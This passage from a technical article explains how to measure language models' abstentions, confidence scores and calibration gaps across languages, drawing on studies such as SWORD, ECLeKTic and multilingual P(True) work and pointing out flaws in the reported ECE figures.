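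But the researchers asked these questions in English, building each one from the English name of the property and the title of the subject, as in "When was Albert Einstein born?" The tiers describe where the facts come from. The main text labels GPT-4o's 22.4% "English", so readers could easily mistake the other two figures for results on questions in other languages. The experiment shows that GPT-4o makes more errors on facts from less well-resourced languages even when the question is in English. Finding out whether the language of the question adds to this would require asking the model the same questions in those languages.

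On the English facts, GPT-4o was wrong on 34.2% of questions about dates, 31.7% of those about relations between people or organisations, 16.5% of those about quantities and 12.8% of those about places. It refused between 2.4% and 2.6% of each type, so its refusal rate barely varied with its error rate. Because error rates differ by type of fact, a set with more date questions in one language than in another would produce a gap in errors unrelated to language.

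It is unclear which denominator FactNet uses for its error rates. The caption of the table by tier defines the error rate as a share of the questions the model did not refuse. The table by type of fact gives the same overall rate of 22.4%, but its right, wrong and refused answers for each type add up to 100% of all questions. GPT-4o refused so few questions that the choice changes its figures by at most 1.5 points. For a model that declined half the questions, the figures would be twice as high with refusals excluded from the denominator.

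Newer models can decline far more often than these two, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA, so GPT-4o's decline rate of 2% to 4% is a poor guide to current systems.

### A model that is often unsure

Companies that develop large models publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section called "Multilingual factual honesty". The company tested a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, on ECLeKTic, a question set from Google that covers 12 languages. The questions are hard by design because they come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them.

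According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the Mythos Preview card, the model was wrong on 12.1% of the ECLeKTic questions and unsure on 55.2%. If it answered the rest correctly, it got 32.7% right, about 27% of its attempted answers were wrong, and it gave a false answer to 18% of the questions it did not get right. The corresponding share for GPT-4o on the third FactNet tier is about 93%.

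That difference cannot be attributed to the models alone, because the questions differ and the instructions may too. If Anthropic's prompt offered "unsure" as a possible reply, that could explain much of the abstention, since Zong and colleagues found that such a prompt made GPT-5 mini answer far fewer questions.

The summary also describes the model as well calibrated because it chose "unsure" over wrong answers. The numbers cannot establish calibration because they include no confidence scores. The model might also have been able to correctly answer many of the questions it declined.

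Averages across languages also don't show how the model behaves in any one language. An average error rate of 12% could mean 12% in every language, or 4% in six of them and 20% in the other six. In ECLeKTic, a question can be in the language of the original article or in one of the other eleven, and a model might know a fact in the article's language and guess in the others. A useful report would give right, wrong and unsure answers for each question language, separating questions whose article was in that language from the rest.

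Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, report factual accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics, but do not break the results down by language. Neither reports ECLeKTic results, so readers can't compare these later models with Opus 4.6 on that test. Both cards include multilingual tests such as GMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many languages, but scores on such exams don't separate wrong guesses from admissions of not knowing.

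The AA-Omniscience results show why the missing breakdown matters. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 had 11% higher accuracy than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but also a 6% higher rate of hallucinations. Its net score, calculated as right answers minus wrong ones, was 0.49. If both changes are in percentage points, the net score rose by 5 points, but it would have fallen by 7 with a penalty of 3 points per error instead of 1. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was 0.57, slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the margin of error.

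Answering more often could do more harm in a language the model knows less well, because a larger share of the extra answers would probably be wrong. It is impossible to tell whether this happened in either case without results by language.

### True, false or unsure

In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested models on statements instead of open questions. They took 500 facts from Wikidata and made four false versions of each by replacing the subject or the object with either a random entity or a more plausible one. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned all 2,500 items into sentences in eight languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Korean and Japanese. They then prompted each model in English to label each sentence "True", "False" or "Unsure". The fixed labels make it unnecessary to recognise abstentions in eight languages.

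Park and colleagues report accuracy twice, once with "Unsure" replies counted as wrong and once with them left out. The share of "Unsure" replies can be calculated from these two figures. The table gives this share, rounded, for two models on the true statements and on the false ones with a random subject.

| Model | Statements | Language | Right | Wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | True | English | 80% | 19% | 1% |
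| Llama-3.1-8B | True | Korean | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False | English | 70% | 30% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False | Korean | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | True | English | 58% | 23% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | True | Korean | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| Qwen3-14B | False | English | 64% | 11% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | False | Korean | 77% | 5% | 18% |

Llama appears better in Korean than in English when tested only on true statements, because it accepts most Korean statements, including three quarters of the false ones. It almost never gives an unsure answer. Qwen3-14B rejects most Korean statements, which makes it look good on the false ones. A test with only true or only false statements would therefore give a very misleading picture of either model's accuracy in Korean.

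Qwen3-14B was wrong on 23% of the true statements in English and 57% in Korean, but its share of "Unsure" replies barely changed. Similarly, GPT-4o did not refuse more often on the types of fact where it made more errors.

Some of Qwen3-14B's "Unsure" replies may be formatting failures, because Park and colleagues also gave that label to any reply that lacked the required answer tags or used a label not on the list. They conclude that the Qwen models' "Unsure" replies are spread consistently across languages. This holds for Qwen3-14B on true statements, where the share is between 18% and 21% in all eight languages. But on false statements with a random subject it ranges from 18% in Korean to 28% in French, and on a smaller Arabic set it is close to 30%.

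Meta does not list Korean or Japanese among the languages that Llama 3.1 supports, which may explain part of that model's result. All eight languages in the main test have far more text online than Swahili or Zulu, so the study provides little evidence about low-resource languages. Judging a given statement is also a different task from producing an answer. A model that accepts a false statement about Wangari Maathai might still decline to name the year of her prize if asked directly.

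### Recognising an abstention in each language

With open questions, researchers must identify which replies are abstentions. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I don't know", but a list translated from English misses many ordinary ways of saying this in other languages. A German reply might be "Das weiß ich leider nicht" (unfortunately I don't know that), which does not contain the string "ich weiß nicht". Swahili builds the subject and the negation into the verb, so a search for "sijui" (I don't know) misses "hatujui" (we don't know) and "haijulikani" (it is not known).

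The search also matches replies that are not abstentions. For example, "Sina uhakika, lakini nadhani ni 2004" means "I'm not sure, but I think it's 2004". The model hedges but still gives an answer that a grader can check, and 2004 is correct for the question about Maathai's prize.

Models do not always reply in the language of the question. In *HealMed*, averaged over ten models, 17% of open-ended replies to Swahili questions and 31% of those to Zulu questions were in the wrong language or mixed languages. A search for declined answers that looks only for Zulu phrases would miss an English "I don't know".

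A missed abstention is usually counted as a wrong answer, because the grader doesn't find the reference answer in the reply. Suppose a phrase list catches only half of the 40 abstentions in language B. The number of right answers stays at 40, but wrong answers rise from 20 to 40 and declined answers fall from 40 to 20. The share of attempted answers that are wrong rises from 33% to 50%, and the model seems to guess in B almost as readily as in C.

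A language model used as a judge can recognise an abstention in any wording if it reads the language well. It helps to ask the judge first whether the reply commits to an answer and then, only if it does, whether that answer matches the reference. A hedge should not affect either verdict. Researchers also need to set rules in advance, the same for every language, for awkward cases such as a reply that offers "2004 or 2006" or says the question rests on a mistake.

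A judge can agree with human graders on most replies and still miss every abstention. If 3% of replies are abstentions, a judge that misses all of them can still agree with the graders on 97% of replies. At that rate, a random sample of 100 replies would contain about three abstentions, too few to estimate what share the judge misses.

Sampling by verdict is better. In each language, a speaker reads, for example, 100 replies that the judge marked as declined and 100 that it marked as wrong, since most missed abstentions will be among the latter. Suppose the judge marks 300 of 1,000 Swahili replies as declined and 300 as wrong. The speaker finds that 95 of the 100 sampled "declined" replies and 20 of the 100 "wrong" ones are abstentions. The corrected number of abstentions is 300 × 0.95 + 300 × 0.20 = 345. The 20% rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the second term could plausibly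 be anywhere from about 36 to 84, and a study should report that range as well. A smaller sample of replies marked right would show whether the judge sometimes counts abstentions as correct.

Telling the model to reply with a fixed word when it does not know, much as Park and colleagues did, makes declined answers easier to detect. But the instruction also encourages the model to abstain, so the results no longer describe what users see when they simply ask a question. The wording also has to be equally strong in every language. If the English instruction covers cases where the model is "not sure" and the Swahili one covers only cases where it "has no idea", the model may abstain less in Swahili because of the translation. Running the test with and without the instruction would show how much of a gap between languages depends on it.

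### Safety refusals and missing replies

Choosing suitable questions can keep most safety refusals out of the count, since questions about prize years rarely trigger them but questions about medicines do. *HealMed* warns that the refusals it counted may result from safety or scope restrictions and should not be read purely as differences in capability. GPT-4o gave a few refusals, mostly in Swahili and Zulu. GPT-5.4 gave two, o4-mini one and Gemini 3 Flash none.

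With 400 replies per language, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 0.7%, so differences of a few tenths of a point between languages are too small to be meaningful. The count covers only these four commercial models. In a partly different group of ten models, the share of poor replies, those scoring below 3 out of 5, rose from 10% in English to 60% in Zulu, and the increase was concentrated in the eight non-commercial models. There are no refusal rates for those eight, so it is unclear whether they ever declined questions they could not answer.

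Many replies without an answer are easy to classify. "I have no information about this" goes under lack of knowledge, and "I can't give dosage advice; please see a doctor" goes under safety. Some replies will fit neither category. Asking for a best guess may help, since a model that lacks knowledge will often offer one, while a model that declined for safety will probably decline again, though it could also give in to pressure. Researchers can put the remaining unclear cases in a separate category and calculate the abstention rate with and without them. If 5 of 100 replies are clear abstentions and 4 are unclear, the rate lies between 5% and 9%.

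Empty replies need the same care. A reply may be blank because the service failed, a content filter blocked it, or the model reached its length limit before answering. Models split text into short pieces called tokens, and the same sentence often takes more tokens in a low-resource language than in English, so a limit that suits English may cut off replies in Amharic. Many services return a code that shows why the model stopped, so researchers can find truncated replies and ask again with a higher limit.

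Any reply still missing after that belongs in its own column. If 10 of 100 Amharic replies stay blank, counting them as abstentions makes the model look cautious, and counting them as wrong makes it look prone to hallucination. If researchers leave them out of one language's total, they should drop the same questions from every other language. A table with five counts for each language (right, wrong, declined for lack of knowledge, declined for another reason, and no usable reply) lets readers calculate any of the rates above.

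## Getting a confidence score in each language

Counting right, wrong and declined answers requires only the model's replies, but measuring calibration also requires a confidence score for each answer. Researchers can read the probability the model gave to its answer, ask the model whether the answer is true, ask the question repeatedly and check how often the answer stays the same, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. All four methods can behave differently outside English, so part of a calibration gap between two languages may come from the method.

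### The probability of the answer

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, the confidence score uses only the logits of the options. In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) forced each reply to open with two brackets, then compared the probabilities of the option numbers at that point. If four options have logits of 3, 1, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.76, which is the model's confidence in it. Option numbers are equally short in every language, so long words don't distort the score. But forcing the format hides cases where the model would have written something else.

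For open questions, the usual score is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. A word often takes more tokens in a low-resource language than in English. The extra tokens don't lower the word's probability by themselves, but at each one the model may give some probability to a different continuation. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but this can inflate the scores of words split into many tokens, because the later tokens are often easy to predict from the earlier ones.

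| Token probabilities | Tokens | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 each | 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 each | 6 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 0.40, then 0.99 each | 2 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 0.40, then 0.99 each | 6 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

In the last two rows, the model gives the first token of the name a much lower probability than the rest. That first probability is the same in both rows, but the geometric mean is much higher for the six-token name because it includes five high-probability tokens. A study that uses the mean could therefore find overconfidence in a language only because its names split into more tokens. Reporting results with and without the length correction shows whether a gap between languages depends on it.

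Wording also affects the product of the token probabilities. A model that is sure of the year of Maathai's prize may divide its probability among "2004", "mwaka wa 2004" (the year 2004) and a full sentence. Asking for the shortest possible answer helps if the model follows the instruction equally well in every language.

Probability scores seem to suit questions that test recall. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely models spread their probability over possible tokens when answering multiple-choice questions. This spread predicted errors in biology with an AUROC of 0.73, but in mathematics the AUROC was 0.55, close to chance.

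### Asking the model whether its answer is true

In the P(True) method, the model first answers the question. It then gets a second prompt containing the question, its answer, and an instruction to reply only "True" if the answer is correct or "False" if it is not. The confidence is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If the logit for "True" is 2 higher than the logit for "False", the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88.

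Translating the labels "True" and "False" can break the method. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, found that both English words were single tokens in all ten models they checked, but in French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, at least one word of the translated pair usually split into several. Reading only the first token would then mean scoring a single letter in French, or the first syllable of the Korean word for "false". They therefore kept the English labels in every language, although they acknowledge that mixing English labels with a Hindi instruction may affect the result.

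Yes/no questions add another problem, because languages differ in what "yes" means after a negative question. In Japanese, "hai" (yes) in reply to "Do you not agree?" normally confirms that the speaker doesn't agree. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight models yes/no questions about moral stories in six languages. When "yes" and "no" were each read as having one fixed meaning, the opening word contradicted the rest of the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions.

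The models also leaned towards "no" in every combination of model and language. On average, they judged an act wrong 22 percentage points less often when asked "Was it wrong?" than when asked "Was it right?". These were moral judgments, so the lean may differ for facts. A tester can guard against it by asking both "Is the answer correct?" and "Is the answer incorrect?" and averaging the results. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for the first question and 0.2 for the second, the second implies a confidence of 0.8 that the answer is correct, so the combined confidence is 0.7.

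### Three languages in one confidence score

A P(True) score involves the language of the question, the language of the answer and the language of the instruction that asks whether the answer is correct, which Yeom and colleagues call the verifier language. Most studies change all three together. Yeom and colleagues varied them separately in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, using ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which gives access to its logits.)

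The researchers used 960 questions from each of three sources, which were a translated TriviaQA, MMMLU (a multiple-choice exam translated by professionals), and LSQA. LSQA is a new set of questions about the cultures of the six languages, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and the researchers checked. Each model received every question in all six languages and was asked to answer each version in all six, giving 36 answers per question. It then judged each answer six times, once in each verifier language. Because the answer was the same in all six judgments, the verifier language could change confidence but not accuracy.

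| What changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Question language | On MMMLU, accuracy was 0.198 higher in English than in Hindi. On TriviaQA, an English question raised accuracy by 0.213 if the model was asked to answer in English and 0.117 if not. |
| Requested answer language | On MMMLU, accuracy varied by only 0.026. On TriviaQA, asking for an English answer raised accuracy by 0.179 for English questions and 0.083 for others. |
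| Answer language matched to question or verifier | AUROC rose by about 0.02 to 0.03 on LSQA and TriviaQA. ECE did not reliably improve. |
| Verifier language | ECE varied by up to 0.04 and AUROC by up to 0.02. |

The MMMLU gap between English and Hindi is probably overstated, because reviewers found major defects in up to 10 of the 24 Hindi questions they checked and in 2 of the 24 English ones. The grading method affected the gap even more. The gap was 0.198 when grading checked which option the model chose, but it shrank to 0.038 when a language model graded the answers and accepted many wrong ones.

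The models often did not answer in the requested language. In a sample that the researchers read, 61% of answers were clearly in that language, but only 34% were when the request was for English. Some of the other answers were names or option letters that belong to no particular language.

The verifier language has a small effect on average but can have a large one on a single answer. One model correctly answered in French that the Great Fire of London was in September 1666. Its confidence in that answer was 1.00 with English or French instructions, 0.18 with Korean, 0.03 with Japanese and almost zero with Chinese or Hindi. Yeom and colleagues picked this case because it had the widest range among 109 answers, so it is not typical. The verifier language can also change how models rank. When only that language changed from English to the others, Llama-3.2-3B fell from second to ninth of ten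 models on ECE.

Yeom and colleagues do not recommend a verifier language. French instructions gave the lowest ECE on all three sets, but they do not explain why, and a difference of 0.04 is small next to average ECEs of 0.27 to 0.37. How well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones is a better basis for the choice, since recalibration cannot fix poor ranking. On LSQA, matching the verifier to the answer language raised AUROC by 0.028 when the question was in another language. When the question and answer shared a language, the study's estimates add up to a gain of only about 0.002 from matching the verifier too.

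When the question and answer are both in Hindi, an English verifier and a Hindi one should rank answers about equally well, and a small test in Hindi can decide between them. If the model answers a Hindi question in English, the evidence favors an English verifier. When comparing languages, a fixed English verifier keeps more of the setup the same, while one translated into each language is closer to a product that runs entirely in the user's language, so a study should say which it used.

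Settings that seem unrelated to language can matter more. When Yeom and colleagues switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode but read its scores without letting it reason, its ECE on LSQA improved from 0.236 to 0.143. This happened because its typical confidence fell from 1.00 to about 0.5 on a test where it got half the answers right. But its AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.572, barely better than chance, so a tester who looked only at ECE would have chosen the worse setting.

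### Agreement among repeated answers

Sampling needs no access to logits. The tester asks the same question perhaps ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. The confidence is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. If seven of the ten answers are 2004, the confidence is 0.7.

The replies must be grouped by meaning, which is harder in some languages than others. Thai texts often give years in the Buddhist calendar, which is 543 years ahead, so a model might answer the Maathai question with 2004 in five replies and 2547 in the other five. These are the same year, but a script that compares strings would compute an agreement of 0.5 instead of 1. Case endings, different scripts and replies in the wrong language also make the model look less sure than it is, and they affect English least. Semantic entropy, which measures the spread of meanings among the samples,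 depends on the same grouping.

Agreement also fails when a model repeats the same mistake. A model that has seen one wrong date in Swahili text may give it ten times out of ten. Training a model to predict its own accuracy may not solve this. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but on other subjects they tracked how consistently the model gave the same answer, right or wrong. The study did not test whether a new language acts like a new subject. If it does, confidence scores trained in English might mostly measure consistency in Swahili.

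A score from ten samples is also imprecise. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer's share in ten samples has a standard error of about 0.14. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds that sampling takes a lot of compute and that its estimates can change with the prompts used to produce varied answers.

### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model for the probability, from 0 to 100, that its answer is correct. This is also safer to translate than asking how confident the model is, because the word for confidence can have other meanings. The French "confiance", for example, also means trust.

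The confidence scores that models state tend to cluster. *ChatGPT Prompting Cannot Estimate Predictive Uncertainty in High-Resource Languages* (2023) prints six randomly chosen examples of ChatGPT judging the mood of English tweets. ChatGPT gave its three correct answers 80%, 80% and 75%, and its three wrong ones 89%, 80% and 75%. ChatGPT has changed greatly since then, and six examples prove little, but Feng and colleagues saw the same problem in low-resource languages, where scores were nearly constant. Clustering makes a threshold unstable. If a model states 80% for nearly every Amharic answer, raising the threshold from 80% to 81% would make it go from answering almost every question to answering almost none.

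*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that asking a model for its confidence score several times and averaging the scores works better than asking once in most settings on open-ended questions, although averaging may push confidence too low when accuracy is high. Converting phrases such as "probably" into numbers worked less well than asking for a number directly.

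Letting the model reason first may also help. Podolak and Verma found in *Read Your Own Mind* that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it stated its confidence straight after answering. Forcing it to reason at length before its final answer made its stated confidence much more useful, even on simple factual questions that don't normally need reasoning. They explain that a long chain of reasoning lets the model explore alternative answers, much as repeated sampling does.

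### Reasoning in English

If reasoning improves confidence scores, the language of the reasoning may matter too. In *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods of estimating uncertainty in 22 languages, from high-resource to low-resource, on two human-curated sets of multiple-choice questions. The models wrote long reasoning, and the researchers did not use a language model as the judge, which removes one source of error that varies by language.

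Methods based on probabilities worked best for smaller models, while having the model state its own confidence worked better for larger ones. This is convenient because companies that sell access to the largest models often provide only text, without the probabilities.

When the question stayed in a low-resource language but the model reasoned in English, the uncertainty estimates improved substantially, and the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages closed. Alfarano and colleagues conclude that models largely understand questions in low-resource languages but are weak at generating text in them. Consistent with this view, *Beg to Differ* (2025) found in 65,000 reasoning traces that reasoning in non-Latin scripts failed to support the model's conclusion at least twice as often as reasoning in Latin scripts.

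Mitra and Agrawal's results suggest that small models do have trouble understanding. On a reading test, Qwen3-4B answered 46% of questions correctly in Urdu and Yoruba, and 85% when the same material was translated into English. A model that understood the originals should not have gained so much. The disagreement with Alfarano and colleagues, who measured the quality of confidence scores rather than accuracy, may come from the size of the models or the choice of languages.

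English can also raise accuracy while making calibration worse. Mitra and Agrawal gave two models a knowledge exam with ten options per question. The table shows the results for Urdu and Yoruba.

| Model | Language of the material | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 23.5% | 0.100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 29.4% | 0.131 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 33.7% | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 28.6% | 0.128 |
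| Qwen3-4B | English | 35.9% | 0.182 |
| Qwen3-4B | Both | 44.6% | 0.176 |

With both versions in the prompt, Qwen's accuracy rose by 16 percentage points, but its ECE also rose by about 0.05. These models were given English text rather than told to reason in English, so the table does not contradict Alfarano and colleagues. Still, anyone who adds English to a prompt should measure calibration again. Yeom and colleagues give a similar warning about short answers without reasoning. On TriviaQA, calibration was worst when the question was in a language other than English and the prompt asked for an answer in English.

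Reasoning in English probably also helps accuracy. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that making a model reason in the user's language can make it less accurate. But the user still needs an answer in their own language, and a confidence score for the English answer doesn't account for translation mistakes. Scoring the translated answer avoids this problem. Even with better scores, one threshold may not suit every language.

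### Choosing by access and budget

The choice depends mainly on whether the tester can read the model's logits and how many calls they can afford.

| Access | About one answer per question | Ten or more answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | Option probabilities for multiple choice; for open questions, the product of token probabilities and P(True) | The same scores, plus agreement among the answers |
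| Text only | One stated probability, after reasoning | The average of the stated probabilities, plus agreement among the answers |

P(True) takes little compute for anyone who has logits, because the model reads a short prompt and the tester needs only the scores for the next token. Yeom and colleagues used 359 GPU-hours to generate about a million answers and 108 GPU-hours to produce six million verifier judgments, so each judgment took about a twentieth as much GPU time as an answer. Sampling takes far more compute. A test with 500 questions in each of ten languages needs 5,000 answers for a single pass and 50,000 for ten samples per question, and long reasoning multiplies the compute needed for each answer. Probes also need access to the model's internal activations. *Shared Doubt* (2026) tests this kind of confidence estimate in six languages.

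Alfarano and colleagues' results favor probability scores for small models and stated confidence for large ones, even when logits are available. Their questions were multiple-choice, however, so for open questions it is worth comparing two methods on a pilot set in each target language before choosing. With 200 pilot questions, half of them answered correctly, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.04, so if two methods differ by only 0.02 in a language, the one that is cheaper to run will do.

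## Measuring the calibration gap and finding its cause

With a confidence score for every answer, a tester can compute ECE in each language. But two languages can have different ECEs for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. To find the reason, the tester needs to measure how far accuracy and mean confidence each fall from one language to the other, and how much less reliably the scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

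### Splitting the gap

The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. Between English and another language, it rises by the drop in accuracy minus the drop in confidence. In the worked example it rose by 25 points, which accounts for all of the Swahili ECE of 0.25. ECE is always at least as large as the absolute value of the signed gap. Any excess comes from some bins being overconfident while others are underconfident, and lowering every score by the same amount will not remove it.

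Ranking should be measured separately. Besides AUROC, a tester can use the Brier skill score, 1 − Brier/(p(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy and p(1 − p) is the Brier score of a forecaster who gives every answer a confidence of p. The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one who does only as well as this constant guess. Unlike the raw Brier score, it adjusts for differences in accuracy.

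Zhou, Zhang and colleagues report enough detail in *Beyond the Final Layer* to make this split. They tested six families of open models (eight in the current version) on MMMLU, using 1,000 questions in each of 15 languages, and on Belebele, a reading test translated by humans into 122 language variants. The prompts included eight solved examples in the language of the test, and confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. The table covers the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on MMMLU. The skill scores are calculated from the published accuracies and Brier scores.

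| Language | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap (points) | AUROC | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | −2.4 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Portuguese | 50.4% | 47.1% | −3.3 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| German | 44.4% | 33.8% | −10.6 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Japanese | 43.0% | 24.0% | −19.0 | 0.62 | −0.11 |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 31.5% | −0.7 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 29.4% | +2.0 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

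From English to German, accuracy fell 17 points and confidence fell 25, so the model became underconfident. In Swahili, both fell by nearly the same amount, and the signed gap was close to zero. In both languages, confidence became much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Right answers in English had 24 points more confidence than wrong ones, while the average difference in the other languages was 6 points. A confidence threshold would do little to separate right answers from wrong ones in Swahili.

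### Comparing languages with different accuracy

A model that reports 100% confidence in every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. Its ECE is 0.10 in a language where it answers 90% of questions correctly and 0.50 in one where it answers half correctly. This gap comes only from the difference in what the model knows, since it reports confidence the same way in both languages.

ECE can also make a model look good in a language it handles poorly. On Belebele, the same Llama model had an ECE of 0.021 in Lao and 0.040 in English, but its accuracy was 32.5% in Lao and 87.8% in English, and its AUROC was 0.60 in Lao and 0.88 in English. A model that is close to guessing among four options gives its choice a probability of around 0.3 and is right about that often, so it is well calibrated but almost useless to a Lao speaker. Comparing accuracy in the same confidence bin across languages,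 as in the worked example, is more informative.

### Bins and sample size

A short formula estimates the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model gets by chance. If the answers are spread evenly over M bins, it is roughly 0.36 × √(M/N), where N is the number of answers. (This treats the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong outcome as 0.45, which is typical for confidences between 0.3 and 0.7.)

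| Questions | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

With 10 bins, moving from 1,000 questions in English to 200 in Yoruba would therefore add about 0.04 to ECE. A simulation gives a more exact figure for real data. The tester keeps the model's confidence scores, randomly marks each answer right with probability equal to its score, and computes ECE. The average over a thousand repetitions is the ECE a calibrated model would have got, and only ECE above that average is evidence of miscalibration.

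Using few bins lowers this noise but hides real errors, since overconfident and underconfident answers in one wide bin cancel out. When Zhou and colleagues varied the number of bins from 5 to 25, Llama's English ECE rose steadily from 0.032 to 0.061. Its non-English average was 0.179 with 5 bins and about 0.23 with 10 or more. The gap between English and the other languages appears with every number of bins tested, but its size varies.

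Zhou and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times and got a 95% confidence interval of 0.039 to 0.088 for an English ECE of 0.046. The estimate is near the bottom of the interval because resampling adds noise, which tends to raise ECE. The English and non-English intervals did not overlap for ECE in five of the eight models and for AUROC in seven, so the evidence for worse ranking is somewhat stronger than the evidence for worse calibration.

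### Accuracy far below guessing

Some of the MMMLU accuracies are too low to be real. A model that didn't know the language at all would still get about 25% right by guessing among the four options, but Mistral-7B got 0.1% in Bengali, 1.6% in Hindi and 5.5% in Korean.

Answer extraction almost certainly failed. The method Zhou and colleagues describe takes the most probable token in the model's whole vocabulary as its answer. If that token is a space or a piece of a Bengali word, the answer counts as wrong regardless of the probabilities the model gave the four options. The confidence scores also suggest this. If the four options' probabilities added up to 100%, the highest would be at least 25%. Llama's mean confidence in Japanese was 24.0%, so some of its probability must have gone to tokens that were not options.

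In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) scored models on another translation of the same exam, but considered only the listed options. Mistral-7B got 27.7% in Bengali, 30.5% in Arabic (against 4.5% in Zhou and colleagues' results) and 41.0% in Chinese (against 16.7%). Llama-3.1-8B got 49.1% in Chinese (against 23.1%). Zhou and colleagues attribute the 23.1% to a collapse in the model's Chinese ability, which is hard to believe because the same model answered more than 75% of the Chinese questions on Belebele correctly. The two studies used different versions of the models, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

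When extraction fails, accuracy is close to zero and ECE is close to the mean confidence, so ECE measures the model's confidence in something that was not an answer. These failures also distort comparisons between groups of languages. Mistral's average ECE was 0.39 in low-resource languages and 0.30 in high-resource ones. Without the seven languages where its accuracy was below 20%, the averages are 0.29 and 0.24, and the difference falls from 0.09 to under 0.05, but only two low-resource languages remain.

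The ECE values have a second problem, which also affects languages with normal accuracy. ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score computed from the same answers, because averaging within a bin can only cancel errors. Mistral's Brier score in Bengali was 0.117, so its ECE could be at most 0.34, but the reported value is 0.50. Llama's reported ECE in Chinese is 0.42, although its mean confidence and accuracy were both about 23% and its right and wrong answers had nearly the same confidence.

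The calculation most likely averaged the bins without weighting them by size. If a model is almost always wrong and has answers in all ten bins, an unweighted average comes to about 0.50, which matches Mistral's score in Bengali. This would also explain why DeepSeek's ECE and Brier score were inconsistent in low-resource languages. But Llama's most extreme Belebele results pass the square-root test, so the problem may be confined to MMMLU.

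An unweighted average can understate calibration error as well as overstate it. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, had a mean confidence of 77% on MMMLU but was right less than half the time, so its weighted ECE must be at least 0.28. The reported averages are 0.24 to 0.26. For Llama, the headline difference between 0.05 in English and 0.23 in other languages is probably overstated. The published confidences and accuracies show only that its signed gap averaged 7 points in absolute value outside English and 2.4 points in English.

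Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration in any language where accuracy is at or below chance. With 1,000 four-option questions, an accuracy under about 21% suggests that the scoring is broken. The tester can then score only the four options, divide each option's probability by the sum of all four, and report how much probability the model gave to anything else.

### Ranking by resource level

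AUROC does not depend on bins, so it is safer evidence about resource level, at least where extraction worked. Llama's AUROC averaged 0.61 in low-resource languages and 0.67 in high-resource ones, and Aya's averaged 0.65 and 0.71. On Belebele, Llama's AUROC had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with each language's share of the web pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web text.

The correlation does not show that scarce training text causes poor ranking. Languages with few web pages also tend to have lower accuracy, and their text tends to split into more tokens. Script seems to matter at least as much. Llama's AUROC averaged 0.71 in languages with a Latin script and 0.59 in the others, which include Japanese and Chinese. The number of web pages is also only a proxy for the amount of text in Llama's training data, which Meta has not released. Testing whether scarce text is the cause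 would require training the same model on different amounts of text in a language.

### Confidence from earlier layers

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and an output step turns the last layer's result into probabilities. Zhou and colleagues applied that step to every earlier layer as well and recorded the probability each layer gave to the model's final answer. This changes the confidence score but not the answer, so accuracy stays the same.

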